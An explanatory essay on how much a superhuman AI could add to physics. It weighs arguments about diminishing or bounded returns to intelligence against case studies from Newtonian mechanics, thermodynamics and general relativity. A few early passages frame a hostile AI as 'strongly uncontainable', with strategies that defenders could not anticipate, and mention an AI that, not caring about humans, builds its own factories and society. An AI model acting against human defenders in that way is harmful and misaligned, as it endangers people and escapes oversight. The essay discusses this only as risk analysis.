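# How much could a superhuman AI improve on human physics? Diminishing returns to intelligence and the state of physical knowledge

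## The question and the terms it needs

A superhuman AI is one that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including physics. People who study the long-term effects of AI disagree about how much it could achieve in physics. Some expect it to find better physics and gain powers that humans could not foresee. Others answer that physicists already know the laws that matter for technology, that progress is now limited by data or computing power, and that extra intelligence would therefore bring diminishing returns.

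Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superhuman AI since the early 2000s, illustrates the first view with an air conditioner. If you asked someone from the 10th century how people of the 20th might cool their houses, they might offer clever suggestions, such as building somewhere colder or running a stream through the living room. They would not suggest an air conditioner, however long they thought about it, because it relies on the relation between pressure and temperature and on electricity to drive a compressor, and nobody in the 10th century knew about either. Even with the exact blueprint, they would have no reason to expect the device to cool anything until someone explained the physics. Yudkowsky calls an agent with this sort of advantage "strongly uncontainable", meaning that it has strategies we would not expect to work even if we read them in full. An agent can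 have this advantage in one domain but lack it in another, such as tic-tac-toe, where there is nothing left to discover.

The example supports an argument from history. People in the 10th century had the same brains as people in the 20th, yet they could not have anticipated what people would do in the 20th. By this argument, we have little reason to think that ours is the first generation to know the true laws of physics.

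We know some domains well enough to set limits in them. Chemists have measured the rules of chemical reactions very precisely and know how those rules arise from the behaviour of molecules. They can therefore say that no agent, however smart, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents, because chemical reactions involve too little energy to alter a nucleus. Chemical bonds involve a few electronvolts (eV), where one electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing a difference of one volt. Typical nuclear energies run to millions of electronvolts. The limit holds within a regime, meaning a range of conditions such as energy, size or temperature. Reactors and particle accelerators work outside this regime, at nuclear energies, and do change one element into another.

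Neither argument settles much on its own. People in the 10th century had no tested, quantitative laws, so how much later discoveries would have surprised them is only weak evidence of how much future ones will surprise us. But chemists in 1890 did have such laws, and nuclear energy would have surprised them too.

The answer matters for catastrophic risk because anyone defending against a hostile AI has to guess what it could do. If the known laws are complete in every regime the AI can reach, defenders can at least say which kinds of attack are impossible. Otherwise, a defence could fail for reasons its designers had no way to consider. A common objection to such worries is that even a superintelligence cannot break the laws of physics. *Resources for Chapter 6*, the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists this among the questions that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take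 up in the book. The objection is true, but an AI could do a great deal of harm without any new physics. Even Amodei, the best-known advocate of the view that intelligence runs into limits, warns of "almost unimaginable power" in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026).

### Marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, set out that view in *Machines of Loving Grace* in 2024, and much of the later argument uses his vocabulary. Economists speak of the marginal returns to labour or land, meaning how much more a business produces if it adds a little of one input and keeps the others fixed. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. Amodei proposes asking the same question about intelligence. The AI he has in mind is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working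 at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

He rejects two extreme answers. One is that such a system would transform the world within seconds or days, which he thinks ignores the time it takes to build hardware and run experiments. The other is that data and social obstacles already limit progress so much that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He credits Tyler Cowen and Matt Yglesias with raising this as a serious concern, though he doubts that they fully hold it. He says he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very smart people would drastically speed up progress.

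Between the extremes, he lists five things that limit what intelligence can do. First, the outside world moves at its own speed. Cells grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Second, data may be missing. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, and he doubts that superintelligence would help them drastically, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Third, some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than today's computers can. The fourth limit is human constraints, such as the law and people's unwillingness to change their habits. The fifth is the laws of physics, which prevent anything from travelling faster than light and set a minimum amount of energy for erasing a bit of information.

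Amodei treats only one of these, the laws of physics, as absolute. Over a longer period, he expects intelligence to provide ways around the others, such as a new experiment in a dish that replaces one on live animals.

Amodei also suggests ways to tell whether returns to intelligence are high in a field. One is to ask whether the same few people keep making the discoveries, which would point to skill rather than luck or lengthy searching. Another is to ask whether someone could have made the discovery years earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Amodei attributes the delay to a missing idea. This second test also works fairly well in physics, because historians can often say what data were available and when.

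In February 2026 Amodei returned to this subject in an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat on the New York Times podcast *Interesting Times*, now using the phrase "diminishing returns to intelligence". He said that the ceiling is extremely high in chess or Go but that the real world has many limiters, and he doubted that a "Machine God" would be much more effective than 100 million geniuses at problems such as those in biology. He later added that an AI that did not have to care about humans could perhaps go to Mars and build its own automated factories and its own society, and that the maximum rate he had in mind applies to changing human society humanely. Part of his limit therefore depends on a choice to treat humans humanely, and that part would not restrain an AI that chose differently.

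Critics who expect more from superintelligence think he sets the ceiling too low without evidence. They point out that human ability varies a great deal even though every human brain weighs about three pounds and runs on about 20 watts, so it would be odd if the useful range ended just above the best human minds. Nobody knows what a much better mind could discover from existing data, or how many experiments it would need. The critics also doubt that the bottlenecks would remain after more intellectual work than civilisation has ever put into any subject, especially if some of it went into robots to run the experiments and into far larger supplies of energy and computing power.

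Human variation is good evidence that minds can get much better, but weaker evidence that better minds would get much further in a field that lacks data. Particle physics is a difficult case for the critics because very able people have worked on it for decades. To that extent, the argument about bottlenecks seems stronger. Amodei agrees that most bottlenecks will eventually be overcome, so the remaining disagreement is about how fast.

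### Three claims that need different evidence

Much of the confusion comes from running three claims together.

One claim is that undiscovered laws would be useful. This is true only if present theory has gaps in areas that technology can reach. A law whose effects appear only at energies no machine will ever produce would be a fine discovery, but it would probably have no technological use. The physicist Sean Carroll disputes the claim that new laws would be useful, arguing that the laws behind everyday life are completely known.

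Another claim is that the known laws would yield far more if someone applied them better. This could be true even if Carroll is entirely right. The rules of chess are complete and short, yet the best programs beat every human. The difference between the two claims matters to a defender. If an AI designs a machine that uses only known physics, people may not think of it first, but with enough work they can check that it would do what the AI intends. If the machine relies on an unknown law, they are in the same position as the 10th-century reader with the blueprint.

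The last claim is that data and experiments are scarce, but thought is not. This can be true even if useful laws remain undiscovered, because finding them may require an instrument that does not exist yet. In Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, the economics writer Noah Smith quotes a version of the claim from Clifford Sosin, who says that a smarter reasoner fills the gaps between known facts faster and better but produces no new facts. Some critics reply that the laws of physics are short enough to fit on a postcard, so a good enough reasoner could calculate much of what humans have to measure.

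Explaining, predicting and controlling are also different abilities. To explain an event is to show how it follows from laws, to predict it is to say beforehand what will happen, and to control it is to make it happen. Three bodies moving under gravity obey laws that a student can write down, but in general nobody can predict their motion far ahead. People can also control something without being able to explain it fully. Smith's example is the German firm Zeiss, which makes mirrors for chip factories so smooth that, on a mirror the size of Germany, the biggest bump would be one millimetre high. Nobody at Zeiss can fully explain how the firm does it, because the knowledge is spread across many employees and their small tricks. Smith thinks AI may find more regularities of this kind, which are too complex for a person to grasp but still usable, and calls them "cloud laws". He conjectures that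 plasma and turbulent air might be examples.

Feedback can also substitute for prediction. In 1903 Samuel Langley, with government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', built an aircraft designed to be stable on its own, and it fell into the Potomac River. The Wrights knew from bicycles that a rider can keep an unstable machine upright with constant small corrections, and they tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel. Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, tells the story in *The AI Folks Don't Seem to Understand Intelligence*, a 2026 column in News India Times, to argue that intelligence is most useful where feedback is fast and clear. The story also means that a limit on how far ahead an AI can predict a system doesn't necessarily limit what the AI can do with that system.

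### Diminishing returns and bounded returns

Returns diminish when each further unit of intelligence adds less than the one before. They are bounded when there is some level that the result cannot pass however much intelligence goes in. People often argue from diminishing returns to a bound, and that step is a mistake. Two simple functions show the difference, with *x* standing for intelligence:

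| *x* | log₁₀ *x* | 1 − 1/*x* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.999 |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 0.999999 |

Both curves flatten, but the logarithm eventually passes any level, though each further step requires a tenfold increase in *x*, whereas 1 − 1/*x* never reaches 1. Computer chips have behaved more like the logarithm so far, because they kept getting denser even as returns to research effort fell steeply. Mukunda cites a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors that doubling the density of a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

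Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, uses "intelligence fizzle" for the position, one of several he presents, that an AI working on improving itself would get logarithmic returns. On this view, most search problems grow exponentially, so an amount of work *w* produces an improvement of only log(*w*), and reinvesting that improvement gives log(*w* + log(*w*)). With *w* = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first round yields 6.908, the second 6.915, and the third changes that by less than 0.00001. The process stalls unless somebody adds work from outside. Yudkowsky counters that human evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

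François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, makes the stronger claim that intelligence has an upper bound. Smith quotes him comparing progress in intelligence to making a ball rounder, where any improvement is slight once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar claim about particular tasks. They think that election forecasts, for example, contain some error that nobody can remove because the events are partly random, and that trained humans are already close to that minimum error. Amodei instead places the limits in the things that intelligence has to work with.

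We cannot tell from a bound alone how much improvement is left. On the curve 1 − 1/*x*, someone at *x* = 2 has half the possible gain still to come, and someone at *x* = 100 has one per cent. Chollet places humans, with their tools and institutions, near the bound. His opponents place them near the start, and because intelligence has no agreed unit, nobody can settle this by measuring. Whether returns diminish also depends on the unit. If we measured intelligence by log₁₀ *x* instead of *x*, the logarithmic curve in the table would become a straight line and its returns would no longer diminish, but the other curve would still have the same bound.

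### How measurement limits the gain from faster thought

Suppose a five-year research project consists of two years of thinking and three of measuring. If an AI does the thinking *s* times faster, the project takes 3 + 2/*s* years, a speed-up of 5/(3 + 2/*s*). Thinking ten times faster makes the project about 1.56 times faster, and thinking a hundred times faster makes it about 1.66 times faster. Even instant thought would make it only about 1.67 times faster. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. Mukunda notes that researchers at Anthropic have themselves used it to argue that speeding up one part of a process tends to move the bottleneck rather than remove it.

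The calculation assumes that the three years of measuring stay fixed. Amodei points out that a better thinker might choose more informative experiments, or learn more from the first round and so need fewer in the second. If it needs only a fraction *f* of the original measurements, instant thought gives a speed-up of 5/(3*f*). With a third of the measurements, the project finishes five times faster. If existing data already contain the answer, *f* is zero and measurement doesn't limit the speed-up.

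How small *f* can get depends on the problem. Sometimes several theories fit all the available data equally well, which philosophers call underdetermination. No analysis of those data can then identify the right theory, so someone has to measure something new.

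## Newtonian mechanics and the long wait for spaceflight

Astronomers before Isaac Newton faced a mild case of underdetermination. Newton knew of seven ways to calculate the planets' orbits, all about equally accurate, with errors of up to a quarter of the Moon's apparent width, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton's Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*. Better observations might eventually have shown which was best. Newton got further by using other facts, such as how fast a stone falls, to find laws that covered both stones and planets.

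Newton published his laws of motion in 1687 in the *Principia*. A body keeps moving in a straight line at constant speed unless a force acts on it. A force changes the motion in proportion to its strength, which in modern notation is *F* = *ma*, where *m* is the mass and *a* the acceleration. When one body pushes another, the second pushes back equally hard. He also added a law of gravitation, under which any two bodies attract each other with a force *F* = *GMm*/*r*², where *M* and *m* are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant of nature.

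### Predictions

For about fifty years, the theory achieved less than it had promised. The worst problem was the Moon's orbit. Its apogee, the point farthest from Earth, moves slowly around the sky and takes a little under nine years to return to the same place. When the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut calculated this period from Newton's law in the 1740s, he got about 19 years. *The Reception of Newton's Principia* (2015) recounts that he proposed an extra force that falls off with the fourth power of distance. His rival Jean le Rond d'Alembert kept Newton's law and suspected something like magnetism. Then Clairaut carried his own approximation one step further, and the discrepancy disappeared. The law had been right and the data good enough for some sixty years, and all that was missing was a longer calculation, which a better mathematician could have done in 1690.

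Sailors wanted a good theory of the Moon because its position against the stars works as a clock, and a navigator who knows the time at home can work out his longitude. Tobias Mayer's tables of 1753 were the first to give the Moon's position to within two arcminutes, which gave longitude to within one degree, or about 110 km at the equator. But *A Cassini pamphlet against Delambre on lunar libration and other issues* (2025) describes the tables as semi-empirical, meaning that Mayer used theory but also adjusted them to fit observations. Navigators later switched to accurate clocks.

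Predicting the return of comets was a more public test of the theory. In 1705 Edmond Halley argued that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were one object, and he predicted that it would return in 1758. Clairaut, Joseph Lalande and Nicole-Reine Lepaute then calculated how much Jupiter and Saturn would delay it, and expected it to pass closest to the Sun on 13 April 1759. It did so on 13 March. For the next return, in 1835, Philippe de Pontécoulant's prediction was right to within two days. For the 1910 return, Philip Cowell and Andrew Crommelin included the pull of all the planets, but the comet still came three days later than they predicted, as *Halley's Comet Over New Zealand In 1910* (2026) reports.

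The error had stopped shrinking because gravity did not cause what remained of it, so a more exact calculation of the planets' pull could not have removed it. Near the Sun, the comet throws out jets of gas, which push it slightly off course and delay it by about four days per orbit on average. Astronomers needed to know about these jets, although a very good astronomer might have suspected them from the delay itself.

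The discovery of Neptune was the most famous success. Uranus had strayed from its calculated path, and Urbain Le Verrier in Paris worked backwards from the errors to the position of an unseen planet. On the night of 23 September 1846, Johann Galle in Berlin found it in under an hour, less than one degree from the predicted place. Le Verrier had some luck, because his prediction was this close even though he put the planet much too far from the Sun. Galle also had a star chart printed the year before, which did not show the planet. In Cambridge, James Challis had recorded Neptune twice that August without recognising it, because he lacked an up-to-date chart. Le Verrier later tried the same reasoning on Mercury, but it failed.

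### The satellite in Newton's thought experiment

None of these predictions gave anyone a new machine. The satellite is the machine that follows most plainly from Newton's laws, and he described the idea in a draft published in 1728, after his death. He imagined a cannon on a very high mountain, with no air to slow the ball. The faster the shot, the further away the ball lands. At a certain speed, the Earth's surface curves away as quickly as the ball falls, so the ball returns to the mountain and goes round again.

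The speed takes two lines to derive. A body moving at speed *v* in a circle of radius *r* accelerates towards the centre at *v*²/*r*, and gravity supplies an acceleration of *GM*/*r*². Setting the two equal gives

*v* = √(*GM*/*r*).

For the Earth, *GM* is 3.986 × 10¹⁴ m³/s² and the radius is 6.371 × 10⁶ m, so *v* is about 7.9 km/s.

Newton did not know *G* or the mass of the Earth, but he did not need them to calculate how long a body would take to circle the Earth at ground level. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away and takes 27 days, 7 hours and 43 minutes to go round, and from this he got 1 hour, 24 minutes and 27 seconds. French surveyors had already measured the Earth's circumference at about 40,000 km, and dividing that by Newton's time also gives an orbital speed of 7.9 km/s. A reader in 1728 could therefore have checked that a satellite would stay up, whereas the 10th-century reader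 with the blueprint of an air conditioner had no way to check that it would work.

The laws also show what will not work. In a set of NASA teaching pages, David Stern tells of experimenters before Newton who fired a cannon and never found the ball. They asked René Descartes, who thought it had left the Earth for good. Escape takes 11.2 km/s, which is √2 times the orbital speed, but cannons of the period reached perhaps 0.5 km/s.

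A rocket can do what a cannon cannot because it goes on accelerating after it leaves the ground. It pushes gas backwards, and the gas pushes it forwards. When a rocket of mass *m* throws out a small mass *dm* at exhaust speed *v*ₑ, its own speed rises by *v*ₑ *dm*/*m*. Adding up these gains from the full mass *m*₀ to the empty mass *m*₁ gives the rocket equation, which the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published in 1903:

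Δ*v* = *v*ₑ ln(*m*₀/*m*₁).

Synapse's *The Tyranny of the Rocket Equation* puts the total velocity change needed for low orbit at 9.4 km/s. Air resistance accounts for some of the excess over orbital speed. A larger part is gravity drag, which arises because the rocket burns fuel to hold itself up while it climbs, as Shortt (2017) explains for the Planetary Society. The table shows what a single-stage rocket needs to achieve a velocity change of 9.4 km/s.

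| Propellant | Exhaust speed | Full mass ÷ empty mass | Propellant as share of launch mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunpowder | about 1 km/s | about 12,000 | 99.99% |
| Kerosene and liquid oxygen | about 3 km/s | 23 | 96% |
| Liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen | 4.4 km/s | 8.5 | 88% |

Tanks, engines and payload have to fit within the mass left over after propellant. Haupt's *Implications of the Rocket Equation* quotes the astronaut Don Pettit's comparison of a can of soda, which is 94% soda by mass, with the Space Shuttle's external tank, which was 96% propellant. Engineers ease the problem by stacking one rocket on another and dropping the lower one when it is empty. If two kerosene stages each provide half the velocity change, propellant need make up only 79% of the mass at the start of each burn, but the payload is very small.

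The exhaust speed of a chemical rocket has a nearly hard limit, because it depends on the energy that the propellant releases, and chemical bonds hold only a few electronvolts each. No amount of ingenuity will give a chemical rocket a much higher exhaust speed than one burning hydrogen and oxygen.

### What an engineer of 1700 lacked

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, 270 years after the *Principia*. How much of that wait could a far cleverer engineer have avoided?

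The rocket equation would have been easy to derive, because it needs only Newton's laws and calculus, and Newton had both. Guidance is harder. A gyroscope, the spinning wheel used to measure which way a rocket is pointing, obeys the same laws, so our engineer could have designed one on paper. But making one with good enough bearings, and using it to steer an engine within a fraction of a second, takes precise machine tools and electrical equipment.

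Rocket fuel required chemistry that nobody had worked out. Chemists identified oxygen only in the 1770s. A cleverer chemist might have found it quickly, since saltpetre, the main ingredient of gunpowder, gives off oxygen when heated strongly. But a large rocket needs liquid oxygen, and making it requires powerful compressors, tight valves and an understanding of heat. Rockets also need light alloys, and aluminium became cheap only in the late 1880s, when manufacturers could extract it with electric current from large generators. Building those generators required copper wire, good steel and steam engines.

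This dependence sets a minimum time even for a perfect planner, because people must make each set of tools with the previous set. Money was also scarce. The Soviet government paid for Sputnik's rocket as a missile to carry nuclear warheads. No ruler in 1700 had a comparable industry to fund, or a similar reason to build one.

Still, 270 years overstates the delay, because for most of that time nobody was trying to reach space. Robert Goddard flew the first liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926, only 31 years before Sputnik. For much of the earlier period, people were learning about gases, metals and electricity, often with no plan to combine what they learned. Greater intelligence could have made that research much faster, but it could have done less about the time needed to open mines and train machinists. We can only guess whether the wait would have fallen to 150 years or to 50. The case supports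 Amodei's point that the physical world limits the pace of progress, but it gives little reason to think that history moved nearly as fast as it could have.

### Steam engines before thermodynamics

The steam engine came before the theory that explained it. Thomas Newcomen built an engine in 1712 to pump water out of a mine. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and the atmosphere pushed the piston into the partial vacuum. The jet also chilled the cylinder, so every stroke wasted heat warming it again. In 1769, James Watt patented an improvement that condensed the steam in a separate vessel and kept the cylinder hot.

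These engineers did have some science. Seventeenth-century experimenters had shown that air has weight and presses on a vacuum. But nobody had a theory of how much work heat could do. In *Reflections on the Motive Power of Heat* (1824), the French engineer Sadi Carnot wrote that people were still trying to improve the engines "almost by chance". Yet by his figures, the best pumping engines in Cornwall already got nine times as much work from a kilogram of coal as an old engine at Chaillot in Paris.

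Carnot wanted to know whether this improvement could go on for ever. He imagined an ideal engine that carries heat from a furnace to a cold body and produces work on the way. It can also run in reverse, using the same amount of work to carry the heat back. Now suppose that someone builds a better engine, which gets more work from the same heat. Part of its output could drive the ideal engine backwards and return all the heat to the furnace, and the rest would be work obtained from nothing. Carnot took that to be impossible, so no engine can beat the ideal one. The limit therefore depends only on the two temperatures, whatever substance fills the cylinder. In its modern form, the largest fraction of the heat that an engine can turn into work is

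1 − *T*_cold/*T*_hot,

with temperatures in kelvins, which count from absolute zero. For a boiler at 160 °C and a condenser at 40 °C, the values Carnot gave for a high-pressure engine, the limit is 28%.

He reached this result while wrongly treating heat as a fluid that passes through the engine undiminished. In fact, the engine converts some of the heat into work. His principle was still correct, but his numbers were wrong. He estimated that the Cornish engines achieved a twentieth of the possible maximum for coal, but his maximum was more than all the energy in the coal. The modern formula, with his own temperatures, gives about a twelfth of the maximum.

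The theory implied that engineers should make the steam hotter, cool it further, and let it cool by expanding rather than by touching something cold. Inventors had also built engines that ran on alcohol vapour, hoping to get more power from the same heat, but Carnot could say without another experiment that alcohol had no such advantage. Using hotter steam was difficult because it meant higher pressure, and boilers already burst too often.

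Carnot printed 600 copies of his book at his own expense, and Asimov Press says it was largely ignored until Émile Clapeyron took it up in 1834. *Reflections of Sadi Carnot* (2025) describes how William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, revived it again in the 1840s, and how Rudolf Clausius used its main principle to define entropy and state the second law of thermodynamics. To end the first ten years of neglect, someone only had to read the book and see its importance, which required no instrument or measurement. An AI able to read everything could do that very quickly.

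Carnot's theory of heat grew out of the study of the steam engine, which was first built to drain mines. His ideal engine run in reverse is a refrigerator, and the same reasoning shows how much heat a given amount of work can move. It guided Carl von Linde, a German engineer who built refrigerating machines from the 1870s and began liquefying air on an industrial scale in 1895. Linde's methods made liquid oxygen plentiful, and Sputnik's rocket used it to burn kerosene. So spaceflight had to wait for a theory of heat as well as a theory of motion.

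### When a new machine needs a theory

Newcomen and Watt could build steam engines without a theory because even a poor engine was useful. A mine owner would buy a wasteful pump if coal was cheap, and builders learned something from each engine. By contrast, a rocket that reaches half the speed needed for orbit falls back to the ground and cannot launch a satellite. Without the law of gravitation, nobody would have known what speed to aim for, or that anything would stay up after reaching it. Theory was therefore necessary for the satellite in practice, though far from sufficient. Engineers also depended partly on useful intermediate steps, as Newcomen had, and armies paid for these because a rocket that falls back to the ground can be used as a weapon.

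Theory was merely helpful for steam engines, but it became more helpful as they improved. The Cornish engines turned about 6% of the coal's energy into work, and the best gas-fired power stations now turn more than 60% of their fuel's energy into electricity. Another tenfold gain is impossible because it would mean getting out more energy than went in. Engineers could have made much of this improvement by trial and error, but they needed theory to know its limit.

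A superhuman AI that discovered a useful law today could draw on factories, chemical plants and precise instruments that Newton's readers did not have. Building a machine that applies the law could therefore take far less than 270 years, unless it required equipment as far beyond present industry as a liquid-oxygen plant was beyond the workshops of 1700.

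## General relativity and how much data a theory needs

After finding Neptune, Urbain Le Verrier turned to Mercury. The planet's perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the Sun, shifts by about 575 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The pull of the other planets accounts for about 532 of these. Le Verrier reported a discrepancy in 1859 and attributed it to unseen matter near the Sun. Astronomers spent decades looking for a planet there, which they named Vulcan, but never found it.

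General relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in November 1915, accounts for the missing 43 arcseconds. It is the best historical case for the view that thought can achieve a great deal with little new data. Newton's law of gravitation was extremely accurate almost everywhere anyone had checked it, and Mercury's orbit was the only known anomaly.

### Einstein's route from 1907 to 1915

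Einstein started from a conflict between his special theory of relativity (1905) and Newton's theory of gravity. Special relativity assumes that the laws of physics are the same for everyone moving at constant velocity, and that they all measure the same speed of light. It follows that no influence can travel faster than light, but in Newton's theory gravity acts instantly at any distance. Physicists could therefore tell, without any new measurement, that the two theories could not both be exactly right.

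In 1907 the physicist Johannes Stark asked Einstein for a review article on relativity. While finishing it, Einstein began to look for a theory that would also cover accelerated motion (Zahavy 2026, *LLMs can't jump*).

Einstein's main clue was that gravitational mass equals inertial mass, an equality that Newton's theory does not explain. Gravitational mass *m*_g sets how strongly gravity pulls on a body, and inertial mass *m*_i sets how hard the body is to accelerate. For a falling body, *m*_i *a* = *m*_g *g*, so its acceleration is *a* = (*m*_g/*m*_i) *g*. If the two masses are always equal, everything falls at the same rate. Newton had confirmed this with pendulums to one part in a thousand, and Loránd Eötvös later confirmed it to one part in a billion.

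Einstein turned this coincidence into a principle. If a rocket accelerated a closed box at 9.8 m/s² far from any planet, a ball dropped inside would hit the floor just as it does on Earth. Because all bodies fall alike, no experiment in a small box can distinguish gravity from acceleration. In a 1949 passage quoted in MathPages' *Controversies Over the Equivalence Principle*, Einstein described this as another way of expressing the equality of inertial and gravitational mass.

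Two predictions follow with very little mathematics. A beam of light crossing the box hits the far wall slightly low, because the box moves up while the light crosses it, so gravity must bend light. Suppose also that a clock on the floor sends flashes to the ceiling, at a height *h*. Each flash takes a time *h*/*c* to arrive, where *c* is the speed of light, and in that time the ceiling gains a speed of *gh*/*c*, so the flashes arrive less often than they were sent, by a fraction *gh*/*c*². If gravity has the same effects as acceleration, a clock on the ground must run slower than a clock above it by that fraction.

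By 1912 Einstein had a theory for unchanging gravitational fields, but he lacked the mathematics for the general case. Since all freely falling bodies follow the same path, the path could be a property of space and time, much as the shortest route between two cities is a property of the globe. Bernhard Riemann had worked out the geometry of curved spaces in 1854. Einstein's friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, helped him learn it.

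Their draft theory of 1913 nearly succeeded. Grossmann had found the right measure of curvature, but he concluded that it did not reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity. This was a mistake, and it led Einstein to spend two years on a set of ten complicated equations that were wrong. In the autumn of 1915, with the mathematician David Hilbert working on the same problem, he returned to the earlier idea and submitted four papers in four weeks. The last gave the final equations, which in modern notation are

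*G*_μν = (8π*G*/*c*⁴) *T*_μν.

The left side describes the curvature of space and time, and *T*_μν describes the matter and energy present. The *G* on the right is Newton's constant.

A week before, Einstein had calculated Mercury's orbit. On each orbit, the theory moves the perihelion forward by an angle

6π*GM*/(*c*²*A*(1 − *e*²)),

where *M* is the mass of the Sun, *A* is half the long axis of the orbit, and *e* measures how stretched the orbit is. For Mercury this comes to 0.1035 arcseconds, and 415 orbits a century make 43. The formula contains no number that Einstein could have adjusted to get this result.

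### Rival explanations of the same data

Mercury's orbit alone could not have led anyone to general relativity. Enough dust near the Sun would also have explained the discrepancy. So would a small change in Newton's law. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall pointed out that the orbit would fit if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. Hall's version failed because it gave the wrong motion for the Moon.

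Einstein's two demands, agreement with special relativity and equality of inertial and gravitational mass, excluded far more theories than Mercury's orbit did, but more than one theory could meet them. By 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström had a simpler theory that met both. It predicted that Mercury's perihelion would move backwards by about 7 arcseconds a century and that gravity would not bend light. Einstein's theory predicted that starlight grazing the Sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds, twice the Newtonian estimate. In 1919, Frank Dyson, Arthur Eddington and their colleagues photographed stars near the Sun during an eclipse, and the results favoured Einstein's theory.

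Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), by a theoretical physicist who has helped train AI models, uses this history to distinguish between explaining a known result and predicting a new one. A theory that agrees with all existing data must still be tested against new data, which is a fair warning about any theory an AI may propose. Still, by the end of 1915, the old measurement of Mercury's orbit had already ruled out both Newton's and Nordström's theories of gravity.

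Einstein relied on a lot of existing data, even though he needed little new data. Special relativity grew out of James Clerk Maxwell's equations, which condense decades of experiments on electricity and magnetism, and astronomers had needed generations of observations to determine Mercury's orbit precisely. Einstein could work with pencil and paper because other people had already made and summarised the measurements.

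Returns to intelligence were high in the case of general relativity. A better thinker could perhaps have found the theory by about 1890, some 25 years early. By then, Maxwell had published his theory of light, in 1865, and Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had tried to detect the Earth's motion through its effect on the speed of light, in 1887, and found no effect. Riemann's geometry and the problem with Mercury were older still. Once Einstein had started, a lack of measurements hardly slowed him. He needed eight years of thought, and a more careful calculation in 1913 might have saved two of them. He had also discovered special relativity, which suggests skill more than luck by the test Amodei proposes.

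Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, doubts that language models could do the same. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have found almost no error in Newton's theory, and it might have added the planet Vulcan to account for what remained. He argues that such models can generalise from data and derive consequences from assumptions, but are "structurally incapable" of the leap to new assumptions. He accepts that an AI could notice the conflict between Maxwell's equations and Newton's mechanics, and that it could plausibly derive the rest if given Einstein's assumptions. His case therefore depends on how the assumptions are chosen, such as the decision to treat the equality of inertial and gravitational mass as a principle. That choice was hard, but his history of it doesn't show that a machine could never make it.

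### The GPS clock correction

General relativity changed physics far more than it changed technology. Its best-known practical use is in satellite navigation. A GPS receiver calculates its distance to a satellite from the time a radio signal takes to arrive, so a one-microsecond error in the satellite's clock makes the distance wrong by 300 metres.

The satellites orbit about 26,560 km from the Earth's centre. Over such a height, gravity weakens, so the simple fraction *gh*/*c*² becomes

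(*GM*/*c*²)(1/*R* − 1/*r*),

where *M* is now the mass of the Earth, *R* its radius and *r* the radius of the orbit. For a GPS satellite, this is 5.29 × 10⁻¹⁰. Over the 86,400 seconds of a day, the satellite's clock gains about 46 microseconds.

Its speed has the opposite effect. The satellite moves at *v* = √(*GM*/*r*), or 3.87 km/s, and special relativity slows a moving clock by a fraction of about *v*²/2*c*², which is 8.35 × 10⁻¹¹ here, or about 7 microseconds a day. The net gain is a little over 38 microseconds a day. Light travels more than 11 km in that time, so without a correction every measured distance would drift by that much each day. If all the satellites drifted equally, the error in the receiver's position would be much smaller, because a receiver also solves for the error in its own clock, and most of the drift would be absorbed into that estimate.

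Engineers could have found this offset without relativity by comparing clocks, much as they did in 1977. Some people in the programme doubted the relativistic correction, so the test satellite NTS-2 carried a device that could apply it on command. They left the device off for about 20 days and compared the satellite's caesium clock with clocks on the ground. The satellite's clock ran fast by 442.5 parts in a trillion, close to the predicted 446.5. Engineers who had never heard of relativity could have cancelled this steady drift by setting later clocks slightly slow.

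The engineers would also have seen a smaller effect. GPS orbits are not perfect circles, so a satellite's height and speed vary, which makes its clock run alternately fast and slow. For an orbit with an eccentricity of 0.01, the clock strays by up to 23 nanoseconds, equivalent to a distance error of 7 metres. Since the pattern repeats on every orbit, the engineers could have fitted a curve to it. Using the theory to calculate the size and sign of both effects before launch saved them a few months of confusion, but satellite navigation did not depend on it. The builders of the first satellites, by contrast, needed Newton's law of gravity to know what speed to aim for.

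Near the Earth's surface, general relativity's corrections to Newton's theory are roughly *GM*/(*Rc*²), or less than one part in a billion. A new theory can be far deeper than the old one and still be of almost no use to engineers if the two make nearly the same predictions wherever engineers work.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Einstein had centuries of measurements to draw on, but Yudkowsky has suggested that a much better mind would need almost none. In *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story with a moral about AI, people receive a signal from aliens at one bit per second. The signal starts to roughly repeat after 16,384 bits. They notice that each group of 32 bits resembles both the next group and the one 512 groups later, and they work out that the signal is a picture 512 dots wide, with four colour values for each dot.

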